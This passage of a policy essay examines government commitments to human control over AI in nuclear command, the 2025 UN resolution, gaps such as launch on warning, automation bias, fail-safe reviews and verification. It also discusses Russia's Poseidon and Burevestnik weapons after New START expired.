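| December 2024 | US Congress | "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision | Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 |
| 2025 | Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" | Submission to the UN |
| November 2025 | China | Humans take "ultimate responsibility" | White paper on arms control |
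| February 2026 | India | Decisions "will remain under human control" | Speech to the Conference on Disarmament |
| 2026 | US | A human in the loop "in all cases" | National report to the treaty conference |
| 2026 | Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" | National report to the treaty conference |
| 2026 | France | Refers back to the joint paper of 2022 | National report to the treaty conference |

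In their joint paper of August 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States made one of the broadest promises, to maintain human control and involvement in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use. Because it includes "informing", the promise also covers the work of early-warning staff and advisers, which most other governments left out of theirs. Shanahan points out that the paper never mentions AI. This omission probably makes the promise stronger, because it applies equally to a machine that follows simple if-then rules.

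Section 1638, by contrast, applies only to AI. In it, Congress declared a US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's decision. A few seismic sensors wired to a command rocket would not count as AI on most definitions, so the section might not apply to them. Its wording also presupposes that the president has made a decision. In Lowther and McGiffin's design, the president would approve the responses in peacetime and a machine would pick one. If officers still turned the keys, a government lawyer could argue that this was enough human action. A bill introduced in 2023 would have gone further by barring federal spending on an autonomous nuclear launch without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

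The American wording has changed slightly. In 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In May 2026 the Trump administration dropped that phrase and added "in all cases". A strict reader could call the new version weaker, because one person somewhere in the process might satisfy it, or stronger, because nobody can now argue that a particular step was not critical. The drafters may just have been shortening the sentence. It seems more important that two very different administrations made nearly the same promise.

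Biden and Xi promised less in November 2024. Their statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they made it together, as leaders of rival countries. In its 2025 white paper, China added that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control, but didn't specify which systems are relevant. People can also take ultimate responsibility for a machine they switched on a week earlier.

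Russia told the UN in December 2024 that it considered human control an important constraint on weapons with AI. It opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. In 2026, according to an unofficial translation, it promised that human involvement and judgement would play a decisive role, with strict oversight by the top leadership. Perimeter could fit this description whether a crew in a bunker makes the final choice or sensors launch the command rockets. In the second case, Russia could say that the leaders' order to switch the system on was the decisive step.

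Pakistan supports human control as a principle and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it, though this is not quite a promise about its own weapons. Pakistan, the United States, Britain and France have all endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea. The blueprint repeats the wording of the 2022 joint paper almost exactly. The United States put similar wording into a draft of its own declaration on military AI, but Shanahan notes that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

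### The UN resolution of December 2025

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which Mexico had proposed. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, for as long as nuclear weapons exist. Such resolutions are not legally binding.

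Six of the nine countries that voted against the resolution have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in control. The other nuclear-armed countries, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against the resolution.

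Russia's delegate explained its vote in advance, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The delegate said that nuclear powers should mainly discuss the subject among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability, and called the resolution premature because states have not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. The delegate was right about the lack of agreement. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), by Su, Wan and colleagues, found that each country has its own idea of human control, and that some may mean a person on the loop. But Russia has since made its own promise about human judgement without defining the term.

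The American position is less clear. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States objected to "a global governance regime" for AI when explaining its opposition to a separate resolution on military AI in general. Klare considers the nuclear vote consistent with the same outlook. That outlook cannot explain why Britain and France voted against the nuclear resolution, since neither opposed the general one. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), given on behalf of all three Western powers after the committee vote on the nuclear resolutions, opens by calling the Non-Proliferation Treaty the foundation for disarmament. One possible reason for their opposition is that Mexico's text begins by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. Governments that rely on deterrence may not have wanted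 to endorse human control in a text that included that claim.

Some supporters had reservations too. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland complained that the resolution did not address what human control requires for nuclear weapons specifically. Egypt regretted that the text had become much less ambitious and that the nuclear powers had still refused to support it. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and opportunities.

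Mexico had assured the committee that the resolution would create no new process and have no budget. This may have won votes, but it also left nobody responsible for following it up. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

Little has happened since. The treaty conference for which the United States, Russia and France wrote their 2026 reports ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In July the Arms Control Association reported that the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put human control into practice. In October India repeated at the UN that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls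 and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

### What the wording leaves open

The table compares the commitments with four ways people could lose control or use that control badly. "Allowed" means a government could do this without breaking its promise.

| Commitment | AI in warning and advice | Delegation to officers | Launch on warning | Weapons already launched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain, France, 2022 | A person must be involved | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered |
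| US, 2022 and 2026 | A person must be involved | Assumes that the president decides | Allowed | A person in the loop for ending nuclear use, but no duty to make weapons recallable |
| Section 1638 | Not covered | Assumes that the president decides | Allowed | Not covered |
| Britain's AI strategy | Allowed | Requires "political" control | Allowed | Covered, if "at all times" is literal |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not covered | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered |
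| China, 2025 | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Covered, if taken literally |
| Russia, 2026 | Unclear | Requires oversight by top leaders | Allowed | Unclear |
| India and Pakistan | Not covered | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered |
| UN resolution | Covered where it is part of nuclear command | Allowed | Allowed | Not covered |

Launch on warning is the largest gap in these promises and laws. A president who fired 400 missiles at minute 17 because of a false alarm would have kept every American promise on human control, because a person decided and people carried out the order. India said in October 2026 that it was prepared to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal arrangement, but a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first would not close this gap, because a government that launches on a false alarm believes it is retaliating.

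Most of the promises also allow leaders to delegate the decision to military officers, because they require only that a human make it. The American promises mention only the president's decisions, so read literally they require nothing when someone else decides, though the drafters probably assumed that nobody else would. Britain promises human political control at all times, which does not fit well with a submarine commander opening a letter from a dead prime minister.

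The American promises of 2022 and 2026 unusually cover decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it. They guarantee a person in the loop when the president orders a stop, but nobody can stop a Minuteman missile in flight. Taken literally, the British and Chinese texts would require control over a weapon all the way to its target. Neither country's ballistic missiles could meet that standard, so the two governments presumably did not mean this.

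### Whether a person in the loop is enough

Even a person with full authority may add little protection because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. They may accept a wrong recommendation, or overlook something because the machine did not flag it. Shanahan expects the bias to be particularly strong in a crisis, when time is short, the evidence is ambiguous and people are under extreme stress. A president with seven minutes to decide would face all of these conditions.

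American Patriot air defence units shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war of 2003. Patriot's software classifies objects on radar and can either fire by itself or wait for an operator. In March the system mistook a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait for a radar-homing missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. In April another Patriot unit reacted to a ballistic missile that did not exist and shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned in training to trust the software. Patriot units also engaged nine Iraqi missiles in that war, so two of the 11 targets they successfully fired at were friendly aircraft.

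Automation bias was one of several causes. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the crew that shot it down lacked some of its communications equipment. But a promise of human control would have to work even when a crew has a minute to act and no easy way to check.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, measured automation bias in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice that they believed came from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty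 of the task and the adviser's described competence also affected the results.

Many leaders probably know a little about AI, which is the worst point on this curve. The experiment is a rough guide at best, because its participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Petrov and the officers who dealt with the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 doubted what their screens showed, but they had good reason to.

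Better equipment could weaken that habit of doubt. If a warning system produces f false alarms a year, and the people checking it wrongly accept a share b of them, the number of accepted false alarms per year is

f × b

Suppose an old system produces one false alarm every two years and its operators accept 5 per cent of them as real. They would accept an average of 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025, false alarms a year. A new AI system produces one every ten years, but its operators trust it more and accept half, an average of 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, a year. Operators accept twice as many false alarms with the new system, even though it produces only a fifth as many. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a military should test the operators and the software together.

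### The case for AI in early warning

*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball, quotes the head of US Strategic Command saying in 2024 that advanced AI would provide "decision advantage" and improve deterrence. In March 2026 the current commander called AI "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps staff analyse large streams of data. Six months earlier, Shanahan had written that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Both statements could be true if AI is used only for analysis outside those systems, but that analysis can still influence a launch.

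The best argument for AI is that it could save time. Su and colleagues mention that it could process sensor data much faster and possibly give leaders longer to respond. In Blair's timeline, warning teams take about three minutes after the first detection to report how confident they are. If software cut this to one minute and every later step happened two minutes earlier, the president could start deliberating at minute 8 instead of minute 10 and would have nine minutes to decide instead of seven. Radar confirmation that the attack was real would come no sooner, because the missiles would still have to fly into view.

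Software could also catch some false alarms, though it would not need AI to check them against sensor data, which is how the errors of 1979 and 1980 were exposed. Shanahan adds that AI could track an enemy's weapons more consistently, help to verify arms control agreements and make warheads safer. Australia and Switzerland voted for the UN resolution but thought it should have included more about such benefits.

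The extra minutes would help only if leaders used them to think. Commanders might fill them with more options, or an enemy with its own AI might move faster too. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI could shorten decision times so much that people would have to rely on it to keep up. Su and colleagues write that fear of missing a stealthy attack could also push states to adopt AI before testing it properly.

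As a modest safeguard, Shanahan proposes that American leaders require staff to disclose any use of generative AI, such as language models, in assessments that support nuclear options. A president who knew that a model had written part of a briefing could at least ask what evidence the model had used.

### Checking whether states keep their word

Verifying that a launch needs human approval is harder than counting missiles or photographing submarines by satellite. The requirement may depend on a few lines of code or the position of a switch, and a government could change either one after inspectors left. Even if a government let foreign experts examine the code, they could not be sure that the military would use the same software in a war.

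The difficulty of verification is a weaker objection to a ban on automated launch than to a ban on missiles. Hiding 100 missiles gives a country a military advantage over a rival that keeps its promise, whereas hiding an automated launch system, or dead hand, mainly increases the risk of starting a war by mistake, and a secret system does not deter anyone. Rivals would share the danger, but they could not reduce it by building dead hands of their own. Governments that are confident they could retaliate after an attack therefore have little reason to cheat. Verification matters most for a government that expects to lose its leaders in a first strike, but that government is also the least likely to let inspectors in.

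States could start with smaller steps. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear powers identify which features of AI systems they find destabilising and agree on principles for testing and accountability. This would begin to answer Russia's complaint that nobody has defined the terms.

Governments can also hold fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent checks that nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold reviews that take AI into account. It warns that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, for example that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

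Reviewers would first have to find out where the military uses AI, including in the intelligence systems and conventional weapons that worry Shanahan. The false alarms and launch systems described earlier suggest some further questions:

- Can officers see the raw sensor data as well as the AI's interpretation?
- Do two apparently independent warnings rely on the same model or training data?
- Can test data reach the live system, as it did in 1979?
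- What does each system do if it loses contact with the people who control it?
- How often do officers reject a false AI assessment during an exercise?

It would take many exercises to learn how often crews would accept a false assessment. Even if 20 crews in a row rejected one, reviewers could be 95 per cent confident only that crews would accept fewer than about 14 per cent of false assessments, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Shanahan calls exercises crucial but insufficient, since no simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

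A country can conduct a fail-safe review without a rival's consent and keep the results secret. Such reviews are therefore much easier to achieve than a treaty, but they give other countries little reassurance.

### Poseidon and Burevestnik after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The limits applied only to heavy bombers and land- and submarine-based long-range ballistic missiles. They covered the Avangard glider because it is launched on a ballistic missile. The treaty's expiry removed no cap on Poseidon or Burevestnik, since it had never covered them.

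The United States did lose the joint commission where, under New START, either side could raise a new kind of strategic weapon. The commission had already become much less useful, because Russia did not accept that the treaty covered these two weapons and had suspended its participation in 2023. In November 2025 the American delegate at the UN called Russia's new nuclear systems "destabilizing" and noted that Russia had tested both weapons while the disarmament committee was meeting.

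The 1971 Seabed Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor outside coastal waters. The United States has interpreted it as exempting vehicles that can travel through the water, even while they rest on the bottom. The treaty therefore probably would not stop Russia from parking a Poseidon there.

A new treaty could limit Poseidon by limiting the submarines that carry it, which satellites can count. Burevestnik would be harder to count because Russia launches it from land. Requiring both weapons to accept a recall order would address the danger after launch more directly, but Russia would have to show other countries how it communicates with the weapons, which would increase the risk of forged orders.
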